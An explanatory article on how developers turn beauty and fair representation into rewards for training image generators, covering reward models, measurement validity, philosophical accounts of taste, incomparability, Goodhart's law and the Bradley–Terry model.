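# Specifying and optimising aesthetic and ethical values in generative models

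## What does it mean to train a generator towards beauty or fairness?

A generative model, or generator, is a trained network that produces new images, text, music or game content, usually from a short written instruction called a prompt. Developers train it to imitate a large collection of existing work. They also want its output to be good to look at or read and to depict people fairly, which imitation does not guarantee. These qualities are difficult to train for because training a network means adjusting it to raise or lower a number, and neither quality has an agreed measure.

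Suppose many people ask the same text-to-image generator for "a photo of a doctor". They want an attractive photograph, but their requests also raise the question of representation, meaning which people appear in the images and how the images show them. The prompt doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but every image has to depict them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for ChatGPT's image generator, gives "a doctor" as an example of an under-specified prompt. Whoever trains the generator decides, on purpose or by neglect, how it fills in the missing details.

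### From a loss to a reward

Many current image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture is left. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) describe how a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which the main network uses to steer the removal of noise. To train the main network, developers add noise to real captioned images and have the network estimate what to remove to recover the original images. They then adjust the network to reduce the error in that estimate, which is called the loss.

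The loss is differentiable, so a computer can use calculus to work out, for every adjustable setting in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Training nudges all the settings in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of images.

Nothing in the procedure refers to beauty or fairness. A generator that matched its training photographs of doctors perfectly would produce dull snapshots and male doctors as often as they appear in the collection. Smith and colleagues point out that the skew can begin before the first step, if the text encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, object more generally that training aims to match the data, while most users care about something else, such as how good the image looks. They add that changes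 that make training match the data more strictly often make the pictures worse.

So developers use a second kind of number, called a reward, which scores an output. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that train a generator to raise this score. In the version that Black and colleagues use, the generator produces a batch of images, some procedure scores each finished one, and training then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable relative to the steps that led to low-scoring ones. Training still uses calculus, but it differentiates the generator's own probabilities, and the score only weights each adjustment. The scoring procedure can therefore be a black box, and developers don't need to know its slope or even whether it has one.

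Their simplest example is file size. Captions rarely mention an image's file size, so asking for a small file in the prompt does not work, and training on more captioned images would not help. But a computer can compress a finished image and measure the file size, and a reward only has to be a number computed from the image in this way.

When no program can directly compute a quality such as beauty, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to estimate it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe reward models for images as scoring functions that combine several hard-to-state criteria (fit to the prompt, fidelity, aesthetics and human preference) into one number. A common method is to show people several images for the same prompt, ask which they like best, and train the network to score the chosen image higher than the others. A reward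 model trained this way is called a preference model. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, calls the lack of a scalable and faithful reward function a central obstacle in visual generation.

Reinforcement learning can optimise a score that has no usable derivative, such as file size, but it still needs a score. Beauty doesn't come with one, so a reward model has to supply it. Because the reward model is itself a network, its score usually has a usable derivative. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, pass the slope of a preference score back through the whole process of making the image. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), a tutorial, recommends that approach wherever an accurate differentiable reward exists, and methods that need only the score where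 the reward is a black box. For beauty and fairness, the choice of algorithm is therefore a smaller concern than the source of the score.

Whatever the source of the reward, training pushes the generator towards outputs that score well, even if those are odd pictures. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which grows as the trained generator's outputs become less like those of the original generator. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, report its use in many projects, from continuing a text to making images. The penalty discourages changes whether or not they are improvements, so it preserves the original generator's mix of people it depicts as doctors as well as its ability to make images that look like photographs.

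### What a program can measure and what it cannot

Franceschelli and Musolesi sort the uses of reinforcement learning in generative AI by purpose. One purpose is imitation, where a reward replaces an ordinary loss. They also distinguish maximising a measurable quantity from improving a characteristic that is not easily quantified.

A generator can be trained to optimise measurable quantities as varied as the overlap between a machine translation and a human one, the number of repeated phrases in a text, and the solubility of a proposed molecule. Researchers can define each of these measures before training starts, but they may still disagree about whether to optimise it.

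The other group contains qualities that are subjective, are hard to define, or have no numerical measure. Franceschelli and Musolesi give helpfulness, appropriateness and creativity as examples. People understand only implicitly what they want here, so a reward function is almost impossible to write by hand. They can still say which of two outputs is better, and a reward model trained on their answers supplies the signal. Faults in the answers carry over to the signal, and the people who give them may be careless or biased, or may disagree with one another. Human feedback is also expensive.

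The survey lists "aesthetically pleasant" content among the things that are hard to express in mathematical form, and it covers ethics in terms of appropriateness, harmlessness and alignment with human values. Philosophers have their own reasons for doubting that values can be reduced to numbers, but engineers have a more practical problem, which is that nobody knows what function to write.

The border between measurable objectives and qualities that are hard to quantify is not sharp. One of the rewards that Black and colleagues tried was the score of an aesthetics predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets. The predictor is a small model fitted to people's ratings of images. Franceschelli and Musolesi's survey classes this experiment as objective maximisation, alongside file size, while Black and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning from human feedback.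 Both descriptions are accurate. The training algorithm optimises an aesthetic score in the same way as file size, but different raters would have produced a different predictor, whereas file size doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Where a number came from is a better guide to how far to trust it than how the algorithm uses it, so the aesthetic score belongs with the qualities that are hard to quantify.

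Developers can also make part of a subjective quality checkable by a program by breaking it into pieces. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) rewards a finished slide with the unweighted average of five checks, each computed by a fixed rule: its aspect ratio, whether it has enough white space, whether elements collide, whether the layout balances, and whether the fonts are readable. This avoids the instability of a learned critic, but the reward ignores everything else about the slide, which could surely pass all five checks and still be ugly. *AesCode* (2026), which concerns generating code for visual designs, describes rule-based rewards as stable but limited to what a program can decide, and preference-trained rewards as able to capture subjective quality but affected by noise in the human labels.

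A photograph of a doctor offers fewer such checks than a slide does. Fairness looks more promising because, given some way of sorting faces into categories, people can measure the share of women in a hundred pictures of doctors. But counting can't determine what that share should be. OpenAI published counts of this kind for its image generator and added that they do not imply a single "correct" balance. Smith and colleagues find that some researchers aim for equal shares for all groups, while others aim to match real-world statistics, such as the makeup of the actual workforce. Either choice sets a target distribution, which is the shares of groups that the generator's outputs are meant to show.

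### Faults in one image and faults across many

Some ethical requirements on representation apply to each image separately. For example, a sexualised or demeaning picture of a doctor is objectionable on its own. A single-image reward, which depends on one output alone, can in principle penalise such a picture, and a filter can block it. In OpenAI's products, a monitor checks each finished image for policy violations, such as sexual or hateful content, and blocks violating images before the user sees them.

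Suppose the generator returns a hundred photographs, each of a competent-looking person in a white coat, and ninety-five show men. No individual image is faulty. The complaint is about who appears and how often, which can be judged only across a set of images, because no single portrait can show every group that ought to appear. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) state in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* that fairness is a property of the output distribution.

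Evaluators can detect such a property only by giving the generator the same prompt many times. For its 2025 addendum, OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times and recorded whether more than one gender, race or skin tone appeared. *GLEaN* (2026), a method for explaining bias to the public, blends more than 1,000 images for a prompt such as "a doctor" into one composite face, which shows a pattern that no single image contains.

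A reward with the same reach has to be set-level, meaning that it depends on several outputs together. In the doctor example, if a single-image reward is higher for images of women, the surest way to raise it is to generate only images of women. If the reward is the same for every group, it gives training no signal to learn from. Onoda and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for scoring images in sets.

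Most training methods, however, need one score per image. *AdaGen* (2026) describes providing that score as one practical advantage of a reward model, since standard statistical measures of image quality exist only over a large number of samples and so make awkward rewards. Scoring images individually works for beauty, because one photograph can be beautiful by itself, but it doesn't help with fairness in who appears, which has to be judged across many images.

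Some stereotypes are visible in a single image, while others emerge only across many. Smith and colleagues separate representation bias, where outputs favour some groups over others, from stereotyping bias, where a generator links groups to roles or traits that the prompt did not mention. One of their examples is a system that produced dark-skinned features for "a person stealing". A crude caricature is recognisable in one image, but one picture of a dark-skinned thief may be unremarkable, and the link to criminality emerges when the pattern repeats. Sexualisation can also persist across a set of images after a filter has removed every explicit one, for example if the women doctors wear less than the men.

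The requirement for variety across images applies only when the prompt leaves the person's attributes open. OpenAI also tested prompts such as "The founding fathers", where the right result is no variation, and it expects the generator to follow any attributes the user specifies.

Recent published safety documents focus on single images. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) both report how often policy-violating pictures get past the safeguards. Neither reports who appears across many images, although the 2025 addendum did. OpenAI may well still measure this, but the published evaluations don't show whether it does.

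### Where a score acts

Scores can influence what users see even if nobody trains the generator on them. Abdel Magid and colleagues list uses of reward models throughout the pipeline.

The earliest stage is filtering the training data. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a classifier that removes inappropriate images and an aesthetic scoring model that filters out images with poor visual appeal. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains its own aesthetic scorer on pairwise judgements from people and models, and uses the scores to put together mixtures of training data. The generator receives no reward at this stage, and it never trains on the images that the filter removes. If a scorer gives low scores to plain snapshots taken in hospital corridors, filtering by those scores also removes the doctors pictured in them.

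Fine-tuning comes next. It trains a working generator further, using the reward and the KL penalty as defined above, and the change affects every image the generator makes afterwards.

Developers can also use a score to choose among finished outputs. In best-of-N sampling, the system makes, say, ten pictures of a doctor, scores them all and returns the best one. Safety filters also select by score, discarding outputs that score badly. Selection leaves the generator unchanged but alters the mix of pictures users see. If the scorer rates one kind of face slightly higher, the system returns that kind more often than the generator produces it. A related technique also leaves the network unchanged, but adjusts the random noise from which the picture starts, step by step, until the score goes up.

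The last use is evaluation, where developers compare generators by their average scores and keep the best. A high average means less if the same score was already used as the reward in training, and Franceschelli and Musolesi ask how anyone should then judge the result. Developers also cannot use an average of single-image scores to distinguish images of a hundred different doctors from a hundred near-copies of one high-scoring image.

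## Why do aesthetic and ethical values resist measurement?

Developers who use a score to filter data, fine-tune a generator or pick out its best pictures assume that the score rises and falls with the quality it stands for. Four problems make that assumption hard to justify for beauty and fairness. Nobody can check the score against the quality directly, people disagree about the quality, some pairs of outputs may have no ranking for a score to record, and using a score can change the thing it measures. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. For example, judges who agreed perfectly might still be judging something other than beauty.

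### Checking a score against something nobody can observe

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply to computing a vocabulary that social scientists developed for measuring quantities such as socioeconomic status. A construct is the abstract quality researchers want to measure, and an operationalisation is the procedure they use to turn observations into a number that stands in for it. Income is a common operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

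The gap between what we want to measure and what we actually measure can do serious harm. Jacobs and Wallach retell a case in which US health-care systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Their models predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that patients with greater needs cost more. But Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less than white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the costs themselves understated Black patients' needs.

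Construct validity is how well a number measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability requires only that repeated measurements of the same thing give similar numbers. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, each of which raises a question about aesthetic scores.

| Aspect | Question for an aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the procedure cover everything that belongs to beauty, and nothing else? |
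| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with measures of beauty that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores avoid tracking something else, such as sharpness? |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that did not go into them? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what people have good reason to believe about beauty? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to the world when people use the scores? |

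The American mathematician George David Birkhoff offered an unusually explicit operationalisation of beauty in his book *Aesthetic Measure* (1933). His formula is M = O/C, where O is an object's order and C its complexity. Complexity stands for the effort of attention that the object demands, and order for the symmetry, repetition and balance that reward the effort. Each class of object needs its own rules for counting the two. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, works through the rules for polygons, where the formula becomes

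M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C.

C is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie. V is 1 for a shape with a vertical axis of symmetry, and E is 1 for a well-balanced one. R adds up to 3 points for rotational symmetry and HV adds up to 2 for edges that fit a regular grid, while F subtracts up to 2 for faults such as very narrow angles. An upright square has V = 1, E = 1, R = 2, HV = 2 and F = 0, which gives an order of 6. Its edges lie on four lines, so it scores 6/4 = 1.5. A six-pointed star also has an order of 6, but its edges lie on six lines, so it scores 1.

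No polygon scores higher than the square on Birkhoff's measure. Order cannot exceed 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. The best triangle scores 7/6, and the best other four-sided shape, a rectangle, scores 1.25. Birkhoff drew this conclusion himself and warned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far". According to Science News' *A Measure of Beauty*, he also denied that the square's rank made it the best shape for a cinema screen.

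Birkhoff's measure does well on reliability, since two people who follow the rules should get nearly the same number. Its content validity is weaker because he deliberately left out colour, material, usefulness and the viewer's background. He also discussed the curve of a vase's outline at length, but omitted it because he could not state it precisely. Critics whom Douchová summarises also complain that the formula favours symmetry over beauty, which is an objection to its discriminant validity.

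Researchers have tested the convergent validity of Birkhoff's measure by comparing it with people's ratings. In *On the beauty of vases* (2023), Hübner and Ufken asked 60 participants to rate how much they liked each of 25 vase outlines on a scale from 1 to 100. The average ratings ran from 15 to 71, but Birkhoff's measure took only two values across the set. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. A later version of the measure, which gives partial credit for near-ideal proportions, reached 0.48. A statistical model fitted to the ratings themselves, using the vases' width, their curvature and the ratio of their narrowest to their widest point, accounted for 96% of the variation in the averages.

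Most experiments in the 1930s and 1940s also seemed to refute Birkhoff's measure. Douchová reports the reply that the psychologists measured what volunteers preferred, whereas Birkhoff wanted to measure a property of the object. Ratings can test a measure of beauty only if people prefer more beautiful objects, which is part of what is in dispute. Defenders and critics could use the same reply to dismiss any test of an aesthetic score, whether the score passed or failed. Nobody has a more reliable measure of beauty to check the score against.

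The choice of formula runs into the same difficulty. *On the mathematics of beauty* (2017) reports that the psychologist Hans Eysenck, after his own experiments, argued for multiplying order by complexity instead of dividing it by complexity. More order raises the score under both formulas, but more complexity raises it under multiplication and lowers it under division. To choose between them, someone has to judge which objects are more beautiful, which is what the formula was supposed to determine.

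Jacobs and Wallach give a good reason to keep trying to measure these values. They argue that validity is always a matter of degree, and that researchers can build it up from several kinds of evidence without observing the construct directly. Social scientists have long studied socioeconomic status this way. This standard is higher than the one machine learning usually applies. Showing that a preference model predicts further choices by similar annotators tests prediction within one kind of data. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from predictive validity, which requires relevant facts from outside that data.

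Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested reward models on 300 photo captions altered to ask for effects that annotators usually mark down, such as poor light or clashing colours. They gave each model the altered caption and two pictures, one made from the original caption and one from the altered version. A large vision-language model, whose choices agreed well with people's, decided which picture fitted the altered caption. HPSv3, a recent preference model, gave that picture the higher score in only 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. BLIP-L, a network that matches images to text and has no preference training, did so in 97%. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real paintings, whose average would have placed them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard, below most modern image generators.

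Guo and colleagues accept that these reward models find conventionally pleasing images, as their makers intended. But the score measures polish, so it is not valid when a developer treats it as a measure of quality.

Fairness is also hard to measure. Evaluators can count the women among a hundred generated doctors, but someone has to sort the faces first. Jacobs and Wallach point out that race and gender are contested constructs whose meaning varies across cultures and over time, and they recommend relying on what people report about themselves. A generated doctor cannot report anything, so every count depends on how an observer or a classifier interprets a face. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) adds that generators are sensitive to the wording of prompts, which also threatens reliability, since a count for "a doctor" may not hold for "a physician at work".

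### Whether models agree because beauty is real

A realist about beauty would say that the scores can be correct or incorrect. *Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) argues for this view from the way networks encode images. A vision network encodes each image as a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. To compare two networks, a researcher can take one image, find the images that each network encodes most similarly to it, and count how many appear in both groups.

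Rusnak compared DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with CLIP networks, which learn from images and their captions. He used photographs from a dataset with aesthetic ratings, and the networks overlapped more on those classed as aesthetic than on the unaesthetic or ambiguous ones. He infers that beautiful images share a formal structure which separately trained systems pick up, so beauty cannot be merely a social convention. DINOv2 matters to the argument because it could not have learned from captions what people call beautiful.

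If Rusnak is right, some disagreement about beauty is error, and a score could in principle be accurate. But his own account suggests another explanation for the networks' agreement. He observes that people mostly upload photographs they think look good, and that the most attractive ones spread furthest. He treats this filtering as part of how machines learn about beauty, but it also means that both kinds of network may have learned from pictures selected by the same tastes. If so, they should agree most on the pictures those tastes favour. Jacobs and Wallach warn of a similar problem with tools that predict reoffending from arrest records. Such tools would probably agree with one another, and their agreement would hide the fact that arrests are a poor record of crime.

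Another, more mundane possibility is that admired photographs more often have a clear subject and a plain background, which could make them easier for any network to encode consistently.

To make the case, a realist would have to show that the extra agreement persists in networks trained on images that nobody chose for their looks, such as frames from automatic cameras. It would also have to persist when the two sets of photographs are matched for subject and clarity, and when the aesthetic labels come from several cultures. Even if these results showed that beauty is real, they would not give developers a measure of it to use as a reward, because the overlap is an average over a group of images and does not show which of two photographs is more beautiful.

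### When disagreement is error and when it is information

Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their account of reliability because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. But it matters when a measurement is based on people's ratings, as a preference model's scores are, because someone has to decide what to do when two annotators choose different pictures.

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume looks for a standard that could reconcile people's sentiments, or at least confirm one and condemn another. He considers the opposing view that a feeling of pleasure describes nothing in the object, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about it without anyone being mistaken. This view would make every annotator right. Hume replies that nobody really believes it when two works are very unequal in quality.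 A reader who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would not be taken seriously.

Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of good judges. These judges have good sense, practice and delicacy of taste, have compared widely, and are free from prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same cask. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other good apart from a slight taste of iron, and the company laughs at both. When someone empties the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

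The story suggests a way to sort disagreements between annotators. If one annotator prefers a portrait of a doctor and the other has noticed that its subject has six fingers, pointing out the hand will probably end the dispute. The first annotator made an error, and discarding the careless answer improves the data. Hume also allows for differences that closer attention doesn't remove, such as those that come with temperament, age or the customs of a country, and he thinks it pointless to blame either side for them. If the annotators still differ after looking again, and each gives the same answer a week later, their disagreement is information about what each of them likes.

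Many datasets cannot distinguish careless answers from stable differences of taste. Guo and colleagues describe how HPSv3's pipeline admitted only annotators whose judgements matched those of professional artists 80% of the time, and used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. The entry test resembles Hume's appeal to the verdict of good critics. The filter on pairs removes both careless answers and stable differences of taste, so the resulting model is trained on little evidence about the pictures that divide people.

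How much information is lost by averaging ratings depends on what people are judging. Hübner and Ufken measured agreement by correlating each participant's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The typical correlation was 0.64 for whole vases but 0.26 for the same curved outlines shown as isolated lines. The average ratings of the five lines lay between 55 and 63, which can look like mild approval of every line even when individuals disagree. Each participant contributed only five line ratings, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was stable taste and how much was noise.

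The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains that Immanuel Kant, writing in 1790, held that a judgement of taste must rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and yet claim to hold for everyone. The pleasure comes from a "free play" of imagination and understanding that no concept governs, so no rule or list of features can prove that a thing is beautiful. Kant tried to justify the claim to everyone's agreement by arguing that this free play must arise in everyone under the same circumstances. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) calls his success debatable.

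A reward model is a rule, however complicated, that maps an image's features to a score. Kant's argument implies that a high score does not give someone who looks at a picture and feels nothing a reason to call it beautiful, even if the rule predicts well.

Interpreters also dispute what the claim to universal agreement means. On a common reading, it is a demand that others agree, so anyone who disagrees has fallen short in some way. *Universality without normativity* defends the view that the claim makes no such demand. If the demand is real, training on the majority's choice might correct a mistake by annotators in the minority, provided that the majority is right. If it isn't, those annotators made no mistake by disagreeing, and the training overrides their taste.

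Shared words can also hide ethical disagreement, as Hume noticed. People everywhere praise charity, he says, but the word already implies praise, so we learn little from their agreement. "Fair" works the same way. Nearly everyone wants generated images to depict people fairly, but they disagree about which images do.

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that can conflict. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. More data or a better statistical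 method won't settle which standard is fair, because the two sides hold different values rather than rival estimates of the same quantity. The same kind of choice arises in deciding whether a generative model should produce equal numbers of male and female doctors or match their shares in the profession.

Jacobs and Wallach propose stating which understanding of fairness a number is meant to measure. Evaluators can then check whether the number captures that understanding, which makes measurement possible. But this gives people who reject that understanding no new reason to accept the number.

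### Pictures that no number can rank

A single score may be unable to record the verdicts of even one careful, consistent and well-informed judge. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang uses the small-improvement argument to show that two things can be unequal even though neither is better than the other.

Take two portraits of a doctor. Portrait A is a sombre black-and-white picture of a woman at the end of a night shift. Portrait B is a warm colour picture of a man laughing with a patient. The judge studies them as photographs and concludes that neither is better. The argument then runs as follows:

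1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. Let A+ be the same picture as A with a distracting reflection removed. A+ is better than A.
3. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So A+ would be better than B.
4. But the judge, comparing A+ with B, still finds that neither is better. Removing a reflection does not decide between such different pictures.
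5. So A and B are not equally good. Neither is better, and they are not equal either.

Chang calls the remaining relation parity and counts it as a fourth way two things can compare. Other philosophers call the two things incomparable, but the choice of label doesn't affect measurement.

A score s represents the judge's ordering if one picture is better than another exactly when its score is higher. Since neither A nor B is better, neither of the real numbers s(A) and s(B) can be larger, so they must be equal. Since A+ is better than A, s(A+) must be larger than s(A), and therefore larger than s(B). But the judge does not rank A+ above B, so s cannot represent the judge's ordering. This holds for any real-valued score, so a larger network or a finer scale makes no difference.

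A developer could require only that the score be higher whenever one picture is better than another. Such a score exists for any finite collection of pictures whose "better than" relation has no cycles. But A and A+ have different scores, so B can tie with at most one of them, and the score must rank B above or below the other. At least one ranking therefore comes from the score alone, not from a judgement that one picture is better. Training treats that ranking like any other, and may push the generator towards sombre portraits or cheerful ones as a result. Giving each picture two numbers avoids this problem. Suppose A scores 5 for mood and 3 for warmth, A+ scores 5.1 and 3, and B scores 3 and 5. A+ then ranks above A, because it scores higher on mood and the same on warmth, but B ranks neither above nor below either of them, because it scores lower on mood and higher on warmth.

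The argument depends on the judge's refusal to rank A+ above B, which critics have explained in other ways. One explanation is that one picture is better, or the two are equal, but the judge cannot tell which. Chang replies that the same pattern appears when people have excellent evidence, as when someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea, then compares the coffee with a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea. Another explanation, which the philosopher John Broome developed, is that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so there is no definite fact about whether A+ is better than B. This would allow "better", "worse" and "equal" to be the only options, but a real-number score would still be wrong because it gives a definite answer where, on his view, there isn't one.

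Comparisons between beauty and fairness fit the pattern even better than comparisons between two photographs. Suppose one set of doctor portraits is more beautiful and another shows a more varied group of people. Someone who thinks neither set is better overall is unlikely to change their mind if the lighting in the more beautiful set improves.

### Whether comparisons are enough

An engineer might answer that none of this matters for training. Preference models learn from people's answers about which picture is better, and the score is a convenient summary of those answers. If the score ranks pictures correctly, it is useful for training whether or not it measures anything.

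This reply answers one worry, because developers need not assume that a picture scoring 10 is twice as beautiful as one scoring 5. But people's choices must still fit a single order, and the two doctor portraits can be used to test whether they do. In the usual method for fitting scores to choices, the probability that people choose one picture over another depends only on the difference between the pictures' scores. Suppose annotators, forced to choose, split evenly between A and B, and 90% of them choose A+ over A. The even split gives A and B equal scores, so the method predicts that 90% will also choose A+ over B. If only 55% do, no set of single scores can reproduce all three results. A defender of comparisons would have to show that people's choices pass such tests for pictures that differ greatly in style, as well as for near-copies.

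Order alone is also not enough for most training, because reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which depends on the distances between scores. Suppose one generator's pictures all score 5, while another's score 1 half the time and 8 the other half. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first generator has the higher average. Squaring every score keeps the pictures in the same order but changes the averages to 25 and 32.5, so the second generator now has the higher average. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because picking the highest-scoring picture of ten requires only their order.

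Comparisons do not solve the problem of validity. An annotator who clicks on the left-hand picture may be responding to its beauty, its sharpness or the attractiveness of the person in it, and the click does not show which.

### What using the number changes

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Jacobs and Wallach describe US school districts that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. The results may have reflected teaching to some extent before anyone's job depended on them, but some schools then manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test at the expense of a richer curriculum.

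An aesthetic score can fail in the same way. In photographs taken by people, rich light and sharp detail often accompany skill and care, so a network trained on ratings of those photographs can treat them as signs of quality. A generator trained to raise the score can then produce the light and detail without the skill and care. Goodhart's law applies only when the measure differs from the goal. If a developer's goal is small files, training on file size doesn't cause this failure, because the measure is the goal. An imperfectly valid score may do little harm while people only observe it, but training a model to raise the score makes the flaw worse.

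The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different danger, which he calls value capture. In Guo and colleagues' summary of his 2024 paper, a person with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers simplified or quantified versions of them, and starts to reason with those instead. Step counts, likes and grade averages are the standard examples. Someone who takes up walking for pleasure and health may buy a step counter and end up pacing the kitchen at night to reach ten thousand steps.

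Value capture often occurs alongside Goodhart's law, but it concerns a person's goal itself rather than the link between that goal and a measure. Suppose a designer's software shows an aesthetic score beside every draft. If the scores rise while she can see the posters getting worse, she has met Goodhart's law, but her values are intact. If she stops asking whether a poster is striking and asks only whether it scores above 12, she has undergone value capture, even if the score tracks good posters as well as it did before. A more accurate score weakens the Goodhart effect but may strengthen value capture, because people have more reason to defer to it.

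Guo and colleagues call aesthetic reward models a classic case of value capture, because the aim shifts from making beautiful images to making images with high scores. Applying the term to the generator is a stretch, since an untrained network has no rich values to lose. The term does fit developers who use a leaderboard to guide their work, and it may fit users. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who keep receiving conventionally pretty pictures will adapt their taste to the tool, which they call "reversed alignment". Their experiments test reward models and generators, so the effect on users remains a conjecture. Testing it would require tracking people's preferences before and after they start using such a tool.

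Simple numbers can also be useful in ways that a richer judgement may not be. Counting the men among a hundred generated images of doctors can reveal a skew that no single image shows, and outsiders can use the count to challenge the developer. The developer risks value capture when it treats reaching the right count as all that fairness requires and stops asking how the images portray the women they now include.

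## How is aesthetic quality turned into a number?

Aesthetic scores for images mostly come from networks trained to predict people's judgements. Some developers ask people to rate one picture at a time, and others ask them to choose between pictures. What the score measures depends on who answered, what they were asked and how the developers handled conflicting answers.

### Ratings of single pictures

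The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, one of the rewards that Black and colleagues tried, has the simplest design. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that it predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" CLIP first turns an image y into a list of numbers e₁(y), e₂(y) and so on. The predictor then computes

s(y) = w₁e₁(y) + w₂e₂(y) + … + b.

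Training sets the weights w and the constant b to bring the scores as close as possible to the ratings. The formula does not include the prompt, so a lovely photograph of a beach gets the same score whether the user asked for a beach or a doctor.

Schuhmann also trained networks with more layers, and some of them predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He kept the linear model because he thought the pictures it ranked highest looked best. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's history through public documents and report that he also chose the mix of training data by his own taste.

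The ratings come from three datasets. Taylor and colleagues calculate that about 60% of the images are photographs from an English-language competition website, with an average of 210 votes each. Another 34% are AI-generated images that 294 AI enthusiasts rated, although the 50 most active supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which are pictures of logos.

The competition voters judged how good a photograph was for the theme of its contest, which is different from Schuhmann's question. A 6 for a skyscape therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 6 for a picture of fear. Photographs in contests with themes such as fear tended to get lower votes, so a predictor trained on the pooled votes may give pictures lower scores because of their mood.

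Training on average votes also hides disagreement. A photograph that every voter rates 5 has the same average as one that half the voters rate 1 and the other half rate 9. The researchers who collected the competition data kept the full spread of votes and found that photographs with widely spread votes were often unconventional, for instance in technique.

Despite its rough construction, the predictor was very influential. Schuhmann applied it to more than two billion captioned images, and the 600 million that scored 5 or higher became training data for the first version of Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image generator.

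### From choices to scores

People use rating scales differently, so an annotator who gives a picture a 7 may like it less than another who gives it a 5. Asking people to choose between two pictures avoids that problem, and most later aesthetic rewards rely on such choices. To convert the choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

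Suppose 70% of raters prefer image A and 30% prefer image B. The odds in favour of A are 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3. The model assumes that odds multiply, so the odds for A over a third image C equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. To get scores from this assumption, pick any reference picture R, and let s(A) be the natural logarithm of the odds for A over R. The odds for A over B are then the odds for A over R divided by the odds for B over R. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

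log(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = s(A) − s(B).

Solving for the probability gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

In the example, the gap between the scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 70% of raters also prefer B to C, the model predicts odds of 49 to 9 that a rater prefers A to C, or a probability of about 84%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. A score of 10 therefore means nothing until we know the scores of other pictures.

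Training fits the scores by lowering the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the recorded choices. With seven votes for A and three for B, the total is −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for A. This is lowest at p = 0.7, so the fitted gap between A's and B's scores is again 0.85.

Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same fitted gap, because the gap does not record who disagreed. Seven of ten raters might always choose A while the other three always choose B, or all ten might find the choice difficult and each choose A seven times out of ten. Both cases produce a gap of 0.85, but in the first a developer could please everyone by giving the three who prefer B a different kind of picture.

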